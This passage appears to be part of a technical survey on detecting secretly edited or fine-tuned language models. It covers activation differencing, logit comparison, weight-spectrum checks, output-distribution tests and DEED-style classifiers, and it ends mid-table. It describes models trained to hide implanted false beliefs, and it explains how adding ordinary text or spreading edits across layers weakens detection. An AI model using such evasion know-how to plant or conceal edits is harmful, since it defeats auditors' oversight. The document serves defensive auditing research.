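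In the last step, steering, the auditor adds a multiple of δⱼ to the hidden states at every token while the suspect model answers unrelated prompts. The auditor uses the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent. When Minder and colleagues steered a model trained on false baking advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a heading about a cake baking method.

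### How much an auditor learns

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty were made by training each of four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on each of five sets of false claims. One set included the claim that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban, which they in fact rejected. Others concerned Roman concrete, the approval of a drug for the disease ALS, and cake baking. Training on a set usually used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. The other 13 models were fine-tuned to do other things, such as give risky financial advice or hide a secret word.

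Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training. These figures are for the best of the five positions. A language model that was given the subject of the fine-tuning judged the relevance, so an auditor who doesn't know the subject would find the lists harder to interpret.

A second experiment tested this more directly. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, had to work out what each model had been trained on. It received the decoded words and the steered answers in one condition, and only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts in the other. It could also send both models a limited number of further prompts. A grader given the correct answer scored its conclusion from 1 to 5.

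| What the auditor had | Further prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of all 33 models. The differences helped a great deal, far more than 50 extra prompts did. However, a score of 2 on a model with false facts requires identifying only the general subject, while higher scores require identifying particular claims. For one baking model, the auditor earned a 3 by concluding that the training had concerned technical culinary instruction. A human auditor could use that conclusion to decide to ask both models about cakes, but couldn't learn from it that the suspect model now recommends baking them at 450 degrees.

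All 33 models had been fine-tuned on something narrow, so the experiment gives no false positive rate. A separate comparison of ordinary chat models with their base models provides some evidence: relevant words were mostly no more common in the differences than in the baselines. On Qwen3 1.7B, however, the grader accepted as relevant seven Chinese phrases at one position, with meanings such as "on this basis", which may have nothing to do with the training. Such a list could mislead an auditor who expects to find something.

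The reference model doesn't have to be the exact parent. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten of the false-fact models using the original base model as the reference, so the differences also included the training that turned the base into a chat model. The trace was weaker, but GPT-5's scores did not differ significantly. This is an advantage over subtracting weights, where an intermediate round of fine-tuning can hide the edit.

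### Why ordinary training data weakens the trace

Minder and colleagues suspected that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its prediction error by making cake-related words more likely in every context. To test this, they ran the suspect and reference models on the same text and replaced the part of the suspect's hidden state that lay along δⱼ with the corresponding part from the reference model. This worsened the suspect's predictions of its own training documents for all three models tested. Its predictions of ordinary text improved for Qwen and Llama, as expected if the shift is useless outside the training subject. For Gemma, they became slightly worse, about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated directions.

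This explanation also suggests that training on other text at the same time could hide the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false documents and added up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 pieces reduced the trace markedly. With 40,000, no auditing agent averaged a score above 2. With 80,000, steered answers were hardly closer to the training documents than the baselines, though a few relevant words remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

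Removing the trace sometimes weakened the model's belief in the false claims. In Llama, adding 4,000 texts eliminated the trace, but the model also did less well on tests of whether it had absorbed the claims. Scores for Qwen and Gemma fell much less. Training on fewer false documents weakened belief in a similar way. Someone can therefore often hide a planted fact by adding cheap, easily available data, so finding no trace with activation differencing is weak evidence that a model is unaltered.

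Later work tries to get more information from the same differences. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies δⱼ by a matrix J before decoding it, where J approximates how a small shift in the middle layer changes the final hidden state. The decoded words then reflect how the shift affects the model's output, so they can differ from the words that the raw vector resembles.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a trained system that describes activations in sentences. For most models taught to hide a secret word, its descriptions of the activation differences included the word. The word often appeared in descriptions of the differences at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the tag that marks the assistant. The activations at these tokens are identical for all prompts, so the auditor doesn't have to design a suitable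 prompt. However, a secret word is much simpler than a false claim, which has a subject, a relation and an object.

### Comparing the scores for next tokens

Minder and colleagues also found that the decoded words were more relevant in later layers and most relevant in the last one. This suggests comparing the models' outputs directly. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the logits, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

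The default procedure takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, it subtracts the reference model's logits from the suspect model's and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token was listed. If the lists were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token would appear in about 0.1% of them. A token that appears in 10% is listed a hundred times as often as expected by chance, which suggests that the fine-tuning favoured it, even if it never becomes likely enough for the model to write it.

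Diff Mining can work where activation differencing fails because it counts these small rises. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the false baking advice, mixed with zero to two ordinary texts per false document. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led GPT-5 to better conclusions at every ratio. The comparison covers only one small model and one set of false claims.

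A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. In a single pass over web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them. The token "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared in 14.9% of the lists, and "chocolate" in 12.5%.

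Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without that list would see "Kotlin" but would not learn that the belief concerned a particular kind of variable in Kotlin code. The auditor would also see "for" and "in" at nearly 8%, higher than "Perl", which did correspond to a belief. Mixing ordinary text into the training can also add misleading tokens, and in many of the models it raised pornographic ones.

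The choice of text affects what the method finds. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, while school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor worried about a particular subject should therefore include text on it. Where a model has learned several things, non-negative matrix factorisation can group tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on false claims about both cakes and code comments, it produced separate groups for baking and programming. Another group consisted of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

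Diff Mining needs the full set of logits from both models, and the two models must divide text into the same tokens. It doesn't need hidden states or weights.

### Reading the weight difference through text

An auditor with both sets of weights can also look for the text that best matches the largest changes between them. Zhong and Raghunathan, who caught most backdoor triggers by monitoring leading singular vectors, used the same vectors for an open-ended audit. They ran a million chat transcripts through each of three widely used models and, for every vector, collected the ten transcripts that aligned with it most and the ten that aligned least. GPT-5.1 then summarised what each set had in common. All three models had directions associated with writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of the transcripts that aligned most or least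 were about Harry Potter.

This audit can find an implanted fact only if at least one transcript touches on it, whereas activation differencing and Diff Mining can find a subject that the text they are run on never mentions. Some fine-tuning also left no recognisable direction. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the samples that Zhong and Raghunathan examined from the training data of one model, OLMo, but none of the model's directions had a political label. One false claim in a large and varied training set could be just as hard to find.

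### What carries over to ROME and MEMIT

Minder and colleagues, Kocher and colleagues, and Zhong and Raghunathan tested their methods on fine-tuned models, not on single-fact edits by ROME or MEMIT. Most of the evidence on such edits comes from Sun and colleagues, who compared next-token probabilities to find subjects and entropy to find prompts.

An answer that emerges at an unusually early layer might also indicate a ROME edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edited models, used ROME at layer 17 to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. With the logit lens applied at each layer, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. In the unedited model, nothing connected with South Africa entered the top ten until layer 39. This is only one example, and the auditor has to know which prompt to try.

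A single ROME edit probably does not leave the broad trace that fine-tuning does. Training on forty thousand documents about cakes rewards a model for representing cakes in every context, whereas ROME's formula is designed to leave the outputs for other keys nearly unchanged. The edit changes the output for another key q by r multiplied by the factor kᵀC⁻¹q / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Since C is the average of qqᵀ over ordinary text, the average square of this factor is 1/(kᵀC⁻¹k). For ordinary keys, the average of kᵀC⁻¹k equals the number of components in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. If the edited subject's key is typical in this respect, the factor is usually about 1/√16,384, or 1/128. An edit that changes the output by r for the Eiffel Tower therefore changes it by less than 1% of r for an average token.

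The direction of the difference in activations is more informative than its size. At the edited layer, the difference for every token is a multiple of r, the vector that pushes the model towards "Rome". The sign of the multiple varies between tokens, so averaging the differences could cancel much of r, but the top singular vector of the differences from many tokens would recover its direction. Running both models in 32-bit arithmetic would help keep rounding errors below such a small difference. A batch of N MEMIT edits would mix up to N directions at the first edited layer.

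An experiment would be needed to find out whether Patchscope or the logit lens can turn r into the word "Rome". Even if they can, an auditor with both sets of weights gains little from the calculation, because they can subtract the weights to get the ROME update, whose columns are multiples of r. The calculation is more useful to someone who can record hidden states but cannot download the weights.

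### Testing whether two models give the same outputs

An auditor who can only prompt the suspect and read its replies can still test whether those replies come from the same distribution as the reference model's. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test for this. The auditor collects replies from both models, using the same prompt distribution and sampling settings, and tests the hypothesis that the two reply distributions are equal. The paper applies the test to commercial APIs, whose operators may be serving a different model from the one they advertise.

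The test uses maximum mean discrepancy, which requires a function that scores how similar two replies are, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The auditor computes the average similarity between two replies from the suspect, adds the average for two replies from the reference model, and subtracts twice the average for one reply from each. The result is zero, apart from sampling error, when the two models' replies have the same distribution. Suppose identical replies score 1, while "Paris" and "Rome" score 0 when compared with each other. If one model always answers "Paris" and the other always answers "Rome", the result is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0 = 2.

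*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the suspect and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model. The test uses the reference model's token probabilities to rank the suspect's reply among the others. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. This version needs probabilities from the reference model but only text from the suspect.

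Both tests measure an overall difference, so they are better at detecting a swapped or heavily altered model than one changed fact. Suppose an edit changes a fact about the Eiffel Tower, and only one of an auditor's 1,000 prompts concerns it. About ten ranks should fall in the lowest 1% by chance, and the edit might raise that to eleven, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

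Running each prompt several times and testing its answers separately is much more sensitive. Suppose the reference model answers "Rome" once in a thousand tries and the suspect model does so five times out of five. If both models gave that answer at the same rate, the probability of this result would be 10⁻¹⁵, which is still significant after correcting for 1,000 prompts. But the auditor needs a prompt about the edited fact, and in a case this clear could have just read the two answers. The test is more useful when an edit has made the new answer only somewhat more common.

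Fine-tuning, heavy quantisation or a hidden instruction placed before the user's prompt can also cause a significant difference in the distribution of replies. An auditor can rule out some of these causes by applying the same quantisation and instructions to the reference model, if the operator discloses them.

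## Classifying a suspected fact from hidden states and output probabilities

An auditor with no reference model can still examine a suspected fact, because a model often gives an edited answer with more confidence than an answer it learned in training. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Edited Knowledge in Language Models*, built the first detector of this kind, which later papers call DEED. They published the work at the conference NAACL in 2025 as *Has this Fact been Edited?*

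The auditor turns the fact into a prompt, such as "The city where the Eiffel Tower is located is", and runs the suspect model on it once. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has gathered information about both the subject and the relation, the auditor records the hidden state in the last layer and the 1,000 largest next-token probabilities. A classifier takes these values and labels the fact as edited or unedited. In GPT-J, the hidden state has 4,096 components, so the classifier's input has 5,096 numbers. An auditor wouldn't know the editor's prompt, so the DEED experiments tested the classifier only on paraphrases of it.

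DEED does not require the original weights or a second model running beside the suspect, but its classifier must first be trained on labelled examples. To create them, the auditor writes several dozen edits into another model of the same family and records the same numbers for the edited facts and for some unedited ones. If the auditor can obtain the suspect's exact parent, subtracting the parent's weights from the suspect's is more informative. DEED is more useful when someone fine-tuned a public model privately before editing it, because the auditor then has a relative of the suspect but not its parent.

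### Why an edited answer is unusually confident

Ordinary training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. Suppose "Paris" follows a prompt 60% of the time, and the other continuations name a district or begin with "the". The model's average loss is then lowest when it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6.

An editing method usually optimises for a single continuation. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the new answer, so the loss keeps falling until p reaches 1. It is 1.20 when p is 0.3 and 0.05 when p is 0.95. ROME adds a penalty that helps preserve the model's general description of the subject, but no term in the loss rewards leaving some probability for other reasonable continuations.

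The DEED paper plots the ten largest next-token probabilities, averaged over a group of facts. In the unedited GPT-J, the curves for facts to be edited and for other facts were almost identical, with peaks near zero and around 0.3. The second peak is presumably the average probability of the top token. Editing shifted this peak to a higher probability for the edited facts. ROME and MEND shifted it most, followed by MEMIT and then MALMEN. MEND also raised the probabilities for facts it had not edited, which makes its edits harder to detect.

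The researchers suggest that ROME and MEMIT make the model reach an answer at an earlier layer than usual, and that answers reached early tend to be confident. This fits the example from *KnowledgeDebugger*, where "Germany" was the top token well before the last layer.

KSTER also uses confidence, but it compares a prompt's entropy before and after the edit. DEED uses only the edited model, so its classifier has to learn from examples how much confidence is unusual.

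### Design of the experiment

The researchers edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, using facts from zsRE and CounterFact. This gave 16 combinations of model, editor and dataset, with 1,000 edits in each. MEMIT and MALMEN wrote all 1,000 facts at once. ROME and MEND wrote each fact into a fresh copy of the original model, so their results pool hundreds of models with a single edit each.

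The experiments used only successful edits, whose number ranged from 127 for MALMEN on GPT2-XL with CounterFact to 878 for MALMEN on GPT-J with zsRE. The training set had 63 edited and 63 unedited facts for every combination of editing method, model and dataset, because the smallest group had only 127 successful edits. The test set contained the remaining edited facts and an equal number of unedited ones.

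The classifier, AdaBoost, combines many decision trees, each of which sorts examples by simple thresholds, such as whether the top probability exceeds 0.8. After each tree, AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples that the tree got wrong. If ε is the weighted share of errors, the tree gets a vote of

α = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

and AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α. Suppose that a tree misclassifies two of ten equally weighted examples. Then ε is 0.2 and α is ln 4, or about 1.39, so each of the two errors counts four times as much in the next round. Together they now weigh as much as the eight examples the tree got right.

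As a control, the researchers trained the classifier on the same facts and labels but took the hidden states and probabilities from the unedited model. With both kinds of input, its F1 score was between 46.2% and 49.8%, about what random guessing achieves. This control tests whether the classifier could tell the two groups of facts apart by their subject matter alone.

### Accuracy by editor

The table gives F1 scores in per cent for the full classifier and for one that saw only the probabilities.

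| Editor and input | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, both | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| ROME, probabilities | 96.4 | 89.2 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| MEMIT, both | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEMIT, probabilities | 86.7 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| MEND, both | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MEND, probabilities | 81.9 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 73.0 |
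| MALMEN, both | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| MALMEN, probabilities | 74.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.6 |

On a balanced test set, a detector that flags every fact has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%. Several of the MEND and MALMEN F1 scores on CounterFact are lower than this. Those classifiers are right more than half the time, so they carry some information, but an auditor could not rely on an individual flag.

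The false positive rate is easier to interpret. It follows from precision and recall when the test set is balanced:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For GPT-J with both inputs, this gives 1.4% for ROME on zsRE and 8.7% on CounterFact. For MEMIT, it gives 13% and 20%. The probabilities-only classifier for MEND on CounterFact has an F1 score of 76.5%, close to MEMIT's 77.9%, but it flags 55% of the unedited facts along with 96% of the edited ones.

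ROME and MEMIT edits are easier to detect than MEND and MALMEN edits, which the DEED paper attributes partly to which layers change. MEND and MALMEN, which use meta-learning, mostly change the last few layers, and they disturb other facts more. On GPT-J with CounterFact, accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 81.0% to 79.4% after ROME edits, to 70.4% after MEND edits, and to 66.2% after MALMEN edits.

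### Hidden states can make the classifier worse

In six of the 16 combinations, the probabilities alone gave a higher F1 score than both inputs together. The difference was largest for MEND on CounterFact, at 17 points for GPT-J and 19 for GPT2-XL.

Hidden states carry little information about these edits. For MALMEN on zsRE, a classifier given only hidden states scored 49.7% on GPT-J and 48.5% on GPT2-XL, the same as the control. But with 4,096 components and 126 training examples, some components will separate the two groups by chance, and AdaBoost may select them over the more reliable probabilities. This appears to have happened for MEND on GPT-J with CounterFact. The classifier given both inputs had exactly the same precision and recall as the one given hidden states alone, so it seems not to have used the probabilities.

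For ROME and MEMIT, hidden states work better, and they work best when taken from a layer before the last. Separate logistic regressions trained on each layer began to distinguish the two groups at or shortly after the edited layer. The F1 score peaked in later layers and dropped slightly at the end. On GPT-J with CounterFact, moving from the last layer to the one before it raised the score from 85% to 90% for ROME and from 67% to 72% for MEMIT. The layer where separation begins could also help an auditor locate the edit.

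The classifier needs few examples. Using probabilities alone on GPT-J with zsRE, ten training facts were enough for an F1 score of 94.5% on ROME edits and 86.0% on MEMIT edits. Most scores levelled off at around 50 examples. For MEMIT on GPT2-XL with zsRE, the score rose from 61.5% with ten examples to 70.8% with 300. More data brought no clear benefit for MEND and MALMEN. An auditor can therefore make a training set in an afternoon, but enlarging it helps little when the edits are hard to detect.

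### Unedited facts that look edited

Confidence is a poor sign of editing if the model is also confident about many unedited facts. zsRE makes this problem look smaller than it is. Before editing, GPT-J gave the desired answer to only 28% of the zsRE prompts, so many of the unedited facts in the test were probably questions it could not answer. A classifier can do well on such a set by separating confident answers from guesses. This might be why the GPT-J classifiers scored higher on zsRE than on CounterFact for every editor.

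*Detecting Edited Knowledge in Language Models* supports this suspicion with a harder test on GPT-J. For each edited fact, the test adds an unedited fact with the same object. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, for example, the added fact might be that Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin. The test uses the same classifier, unchanged.

For MEMIT on zsRE, the F1 score fell from 88.7% to 71.3%. Recall hardly changed, at 91%, so the fall came from more false positives. Calculated from the new F1 score and recall, precision was about 59% and the false positive rate was about 64%, compared with 13% in the standard test. The change was much smaller on CounterFact, where the F1 score fell from 77.9% to 72.8% and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 27%.

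The researchers think the prompts' internal representations become more similar when the answers match. The matched facts may also have been ones the model had already learned, and the classifier may have mislabeled this ordinary knowledge as an edit. Comparing the error rates on facts the model answers with high and low confidence would help distinguish these explanations. Under either explanation, an auditor should use unedited training examples that resemble the suspected facts, including well-known facts if the suspected ones are well known.

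### Moving to another model

An auditor will rarely have labelled edits from the suspect model, because anyone who knows some of its edits would probably know the rest. The DEED researchers therefore trained classifiers on edited copies of GPT-J and GPT2-XL, then applied them to edited copies of GPT-JT and lima, which are instruction-tuned versions of those two models.

The classifiers transferred well to the descendants, with F1 scores between 91% and 95% for ROME, 71% and 79% for MEMIT, and 70% and 76% for MALMEN. The paper describes these results as on a par with those on the original model, which is true of most combinations of editing method, model and dataset. The largest drop was for MEMIT on GPT-J with zsRE, from 88.7% to 79.4%, while the score for MALMEN on GPT-J with CounterFact rose from 62.0% to 69.6%.

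In this experiment, the instruction tuning came before the edits, so the results don't cover a model fine-tuned after editing. Further training can weaken an edit's effect on the answer, and might also reduce the extra confidence that makes the edit detectable.

The training and test facts also came from the same dataset each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a classifier trained on one form of prompt would work on another. zsRE contains questions, such as "In what capacity did Andrea Guatelli play football?", whereas CounterFact contains unfinished statements. A model's typical confidence can differ between the two forms, and MALMEN raises confidence so little that a threshold learned on one form may be useless on the other. An auditor can avoid this by writing the training edits in the same form as the suspected facts.

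### Sorting edits by kind

An auditor can't tell from the label "edited" whether an edit was a correction or an attack. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to make the classifier distinguish between types of edit as well. Their benchmark has five types: factual updates, misinformation, offensive statements, biased statements, and advice that encourages harmful behaviour. It contains 1,432 examples, including 275 unedited ones that form a sixth class.

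The experiment wrote all the edits in a batch into each of four models: Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama2-13B-chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT2-XL. It used three editors that do not depend on a named subject. FT-M trains the MLP of a single layer on the new answers, GRACE adds a codebook of stored answers without changing the weights, and UnKE changes the weights of a chosen layer. The experiment covers two cases that DEED left out, fine-tuning and added modules.

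Li and colleagues trained eight classifiers on 70% of the examples and tested them on the rest. Five used the last-layer hidden state, and the other three used BERT, an older language model that turns text into vectors, to read the prompt and the suspect model's reply. Two of the BERT classifiers also received the probabilities of the reply's tokens. The average F1 score was 74.5%, and the best classifier had an error rate of 13.8%. The table shows F1 scores for four of the classifiers on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

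| Classifier and input | FT-M | GRACE | UnKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, hidden state | 62.3 | 61.5 | 62.6 |
| Logistic regression, hidden state | 84.2 | 83.4 | 84.7 |
| BERT, text only | 77.1 | 76.3 | 79.6 |
| BERT, text and probabilities | 86.1 | 76.2 | 81.8 |

AdaBoost did far worse than logistic regression on identical hidden states for every model and editor in the study. The tasks differ, but this suggests that DEED's weak performance with hidden states is partly due to its choice of classifier.

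The text-only scores call for caution, because much of what the classifiers do may be ordinary topic classification. A classifier that takes only the question and the reply as input has no access to any trace of editing inside the model, but it can still label a bigoted reply as bias and a question about the office a politician holds as a factual update.

The results on failed edits support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues kept these edits in the test because an attacker's edits may fail too. On GPT2-XL, the model gave the desired answer 1.4% of the time both before and after editing with UnKE, yet logistic regression scored 80.9% on these edits. Li and colleagues conclude that even failed edits leave traces that reveal what the editor intended. This is possible, since UnKE did change the weights, but a classifier that recognised the topic of the question would have scored well too.

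A control like DEED's, with the same labels but inputs from the unedited model, would help settle the matter. Li and colleagues ran a related test, applying classifiers trained on edited models to unedited ones. Performance dropped sharply, and the classifiers often reported edits where there were none. This would be expected if they had learned to recognise harmful topics.

Unedited items were the hardest class to identify throughout. The test set should contain about 82 of them, and the text-only classifier mislabelled an average of 24 as edited. Adding token probabilities through a small recurrent network raised this to 31, but cut the number of edited items mislabelled as unedited from 34 to 13, out of about 347. With the probabilities, the classifier was more likely to label both edited and unedited facts as edited.

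One error that Li and colleagues report shows how this happens. When asked how to become an adult film star, the model edited with FT-M began its reply with probabilities mostly above 0.9, and the classifier mistook this unedited item for harmful advice. With GRACE, the classifier made the opposite error, labeling an edited reply about tax fraud as unedited when its first token had a probability of only 0.06. Adding probabilities also didn't improve the GRACE results in the table, except for a slight gain on GPT2-XL.

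### Edits placed in the prompt

Someone who operates a model behind an interface can change its answer without changing its weights. In-context editing does this by placing the new fact, usually with some worked examples, before the user's question. Comparing weights cannot detect such an edit, but the model may still assign unusually high probability to the answer supplied in the prompt.

*How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) tested this with the in-context editor IKE and facts from CounterFact. It used 2,000 edits as examples of the edited class. A logistic regression using only the ten largest next-token probabilities had an F1 score above 80% on all three models in the study.

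Needing ten probabilities instead of 1,000 matters in practice because commercial interfaces limit how many they return. When Li and colleagues checked, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 per token, Grok returned eight, and Claude returned none.

This experiment made classification easy, however, because the edited prompts contained IKE's added text and the unedited prompts contained only the question. The classifier may have learned to recognise any prompt that supplies an answer, true or false. Many services legitimately put retrieved documents before a user's question, and the classifier could flag those prompts as edited. A fairer test would use unedited examples with a true, relevant passage in the prompt.

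### Editors the classifier has not seen

DEED tested each classifier only on the editor it was trained on. ROME and MALMEN leave signals of such different strength that a threshold learned from one would probably fit the other badly. A classifier trained only on ROME's very confident edits could easily miss MALMEN's.

Li and colleagues trained classifiers on edits from one editor, tested them on edits from another, and found the results promising. In 111 of 144 comparisons, the score stayed above 60% of its value on the editor used in training. This standard is lenient, since a classifier could fall from 84% to 51% and still meet it. The topics were also the same for every editor, so any part of the score that came from recognising topics would have carried over. The averages by class are consistent with this. For logistic regression on unfamiliar editors, the F1 score was 69% for factual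 updates but only 34% for unedited items, the class that most directly tests whether the model's answer has been altered.

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark that measures how malicious edits affect a model's reasoning. They repeated DEED-style detection on GPT2-XL. The classifiers detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, and could also detect IKE edits from output probabilities alone. But they had to be trained for each editing method and did not generalise well to others.

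Of the two findings on transfer, Mao and colleagues' is the safer guide for an audit, because their classifiers had to separate edited facts from unedited ones and could not benefit from recognising types of harmful content. An auditor who doesn't know the editor could train one classifier for each plausible method and flag a fact if any of them does. This would catch more edits but also raise more false alarms. Four classifiers with a false positive rate of 10% each would together flag 34% of unedited facts if their errors were independent. Training a single classifier on a mixture of editors might avoid some of these false alarms, but it would still need a threshold low enough to catch MALMEN edits without flagging everything the model knows well.

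## Telling edited weights from untouched weights without the original

DEED and similar classifiers need a suspected fact to test. An auditor who has neither a suspected fact nor the original weights can still search the suspect model's weight matrices for patterns that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. In *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, an earlier version of *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in matrices edited with ROME. They edited GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B one fact at a time and kept 100 successful edits for each of 31 CounterFact relations. EditScope, their method for reading out the edited fact's new object, starts from a matrix already known to be edited, so the auditor has to find the edited layer first.

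### The vectors that neurons write

Each component of a key vector is the activation of one neuron in the MLP. The product Wk adds up the columns of W, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, so column i is the vector that neuron i writes into the hidden state. In GPT-J, each MLP output matrix has 16,384 of these columns. (Youssef and colleagues write the matrix the other way round and call the same vectors rows.)

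Every column of ROME's update is a multiple of r, so the edit moves each neuron's column of the weight matrix either towards r or away from it, depending on the sign of that neuron's component in C⁻¹k. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the columns move in the same direction, while in Llama 3 about half move in each direction.

The neurons' activation functions may explain the difference. In the two GPT models, a neuron's activation can be large and positive but never far below zero, whereas a Llama 3 neuron multiplies two signals and can produce large values of either sign. This is only a guess, because multiplying by C⁻¹ can change the signs.

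If most columns move the same way, they become more similar in direction. Cosine similarity measures this. It is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Youssef and colleagues average it over all pairs of columns:

pcs(W) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

where n is the number of columns. GPT-J has 134 million pairs per matrix, but an auditor doesn't have to compute them one by one. Scaling every column to length one and adding them all up gives a vector s, whose squared length is n plus the sum of all the cosines. The average is therefore (‖s‖² − n) / (n² − n).

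For example, suppose four neurons write the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). These cancel out, so s is zero and the average cosine between pairs is −4/12, or −0.33. Adding (1, 1) to all four gives (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0), and the average rises to 0.58. Adding (1, 1) to the first two and subtracting it from the other two gives (2, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). The average is then −0.28, close to its original value, although every vector has moved as far as it did in the first case.

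Measurements on real models follow the same pattern. The table gives the average cosine for the unedited matrix and the lowest and highest averages among the 31 relations after editing.

| Matrix | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.00009 | 0.00019 | about 0 |
| Edited, lowest relation | 0.0055 | 0.0016 | −0.0000005 |
| Edited, highest relation | 0.0179 | 0.0053 | −0.0000003 |

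The largest rise in GPT2-XL was more than 175-fold, for edits about twin cities. In GPT-J it was more than 25-fold, for edits about what a thing is named after, but a few extreme edits probably account for much of it, since the standard deviation for that relation was 0.025, about five times the mean. For 28 of the 31 relations, the GPT-J average was between 8 and 15 times the unedited value. Youssef and colleagues found similar trends with a second set of facts, from the knowledge base YAGO.

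A slight push is enough to produce averages this small. If an edit moves 80% of the columns one way by a fraction a of their length, and the other 20% the opposite way by the same fraction, the net push is 0.6a and the average cosine rises by about (0.6a)². A rise of 0.0017, typical for GPT-J, corresponds to an a of about 0.07. If the columns split evenly, the net push is zero for any a, which is why the measure cannot detect ROME edits in Llama 3.

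Without the original model, an auditor can calculate the measure for every layer and look for one that stands out. Youssef and colleagues plotted the edited matrices against the unedited matrices of all layers and describe the edited ones as easy to distinguish in the GPT models, but they set no threshold and report no error rate. Their unedited examples are the layers of one original model at a time, so there are only 28 for GPT-J. Even if a threshold flagged none of the 28, the false positive rate could be as high as 10% at the 95% confidence level. Because an auditor has to check every layer, even a 1% false positive rate per layer would lead them to flag about a quarter of unedited GPT-J models if the errors were independent.

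The signal would probably be much weaker for a single MEMIT edit. If MEMIT divided the gap r evenly over six layers, each layer would get a sixth of it, and the average cosine would rise by only 1/36 as much. In GPT-J, that would add about 0.00005 to an unedited value of 0.00019, which natural differences between layers could easily hide.

### Edits among the largest pieces of a matrix

Pushes towards and away from r cancel in the average cosine but not in the SVD. The square of a matrix's largest singular value is the maximum of Σ (uᵀwᵢ)² over unit vectors u, where the wᵢ are the matrix's columns. Squaring removes the signs, so a column pushed away from r counts as much as one pushed towards it.

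*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes each rank-one piece of the SVD, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, as a separate mapping from input to output. It takes the key's component along vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ and writes the result along uᵢ. Training creates these mappings too, and the model's general abilities depend on them. Every matrix has a largest piece, so finding one is not by itself evidence of editing.

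Whether an edit becomes the largest piece depends on its size relative to the trained weights. Suppose an unedited matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and an edit adds 4 to the second entry. The singular values become 5 and 3, and the largest piece writes in the edit's direction. If the edit adds only 1, the singular values are 3 and 2, and the edit is in the second piece.

Youssef and colleagues measured how well the pieces match the true update by taking the highest cosine similarity between their columns. The columns of a piece are all multiples of its uᵢ, so this is the absolute cosine between r and uᵢ. It therefore tests only the match with what the edit writes, not whether vᵢ matches the direction that identifies the subject.

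For the largest piece, the average match was 0.98 in GPT2-XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and 0.20 in Llama 3. The edit may still be present in Llama 3's leading pieces despite the low figure. The vectors uᵢ are perpendicular and span the whole output space, so the squares of their cosines with r add up to 1, and each square is the share of r that lies along that uᵢ. The average of a square is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, so the average shares can be calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

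The table gives these shares, together with how often the model still gave the new answer after Youssef and colleagues removed the leading pieces.

| Leading pieces | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
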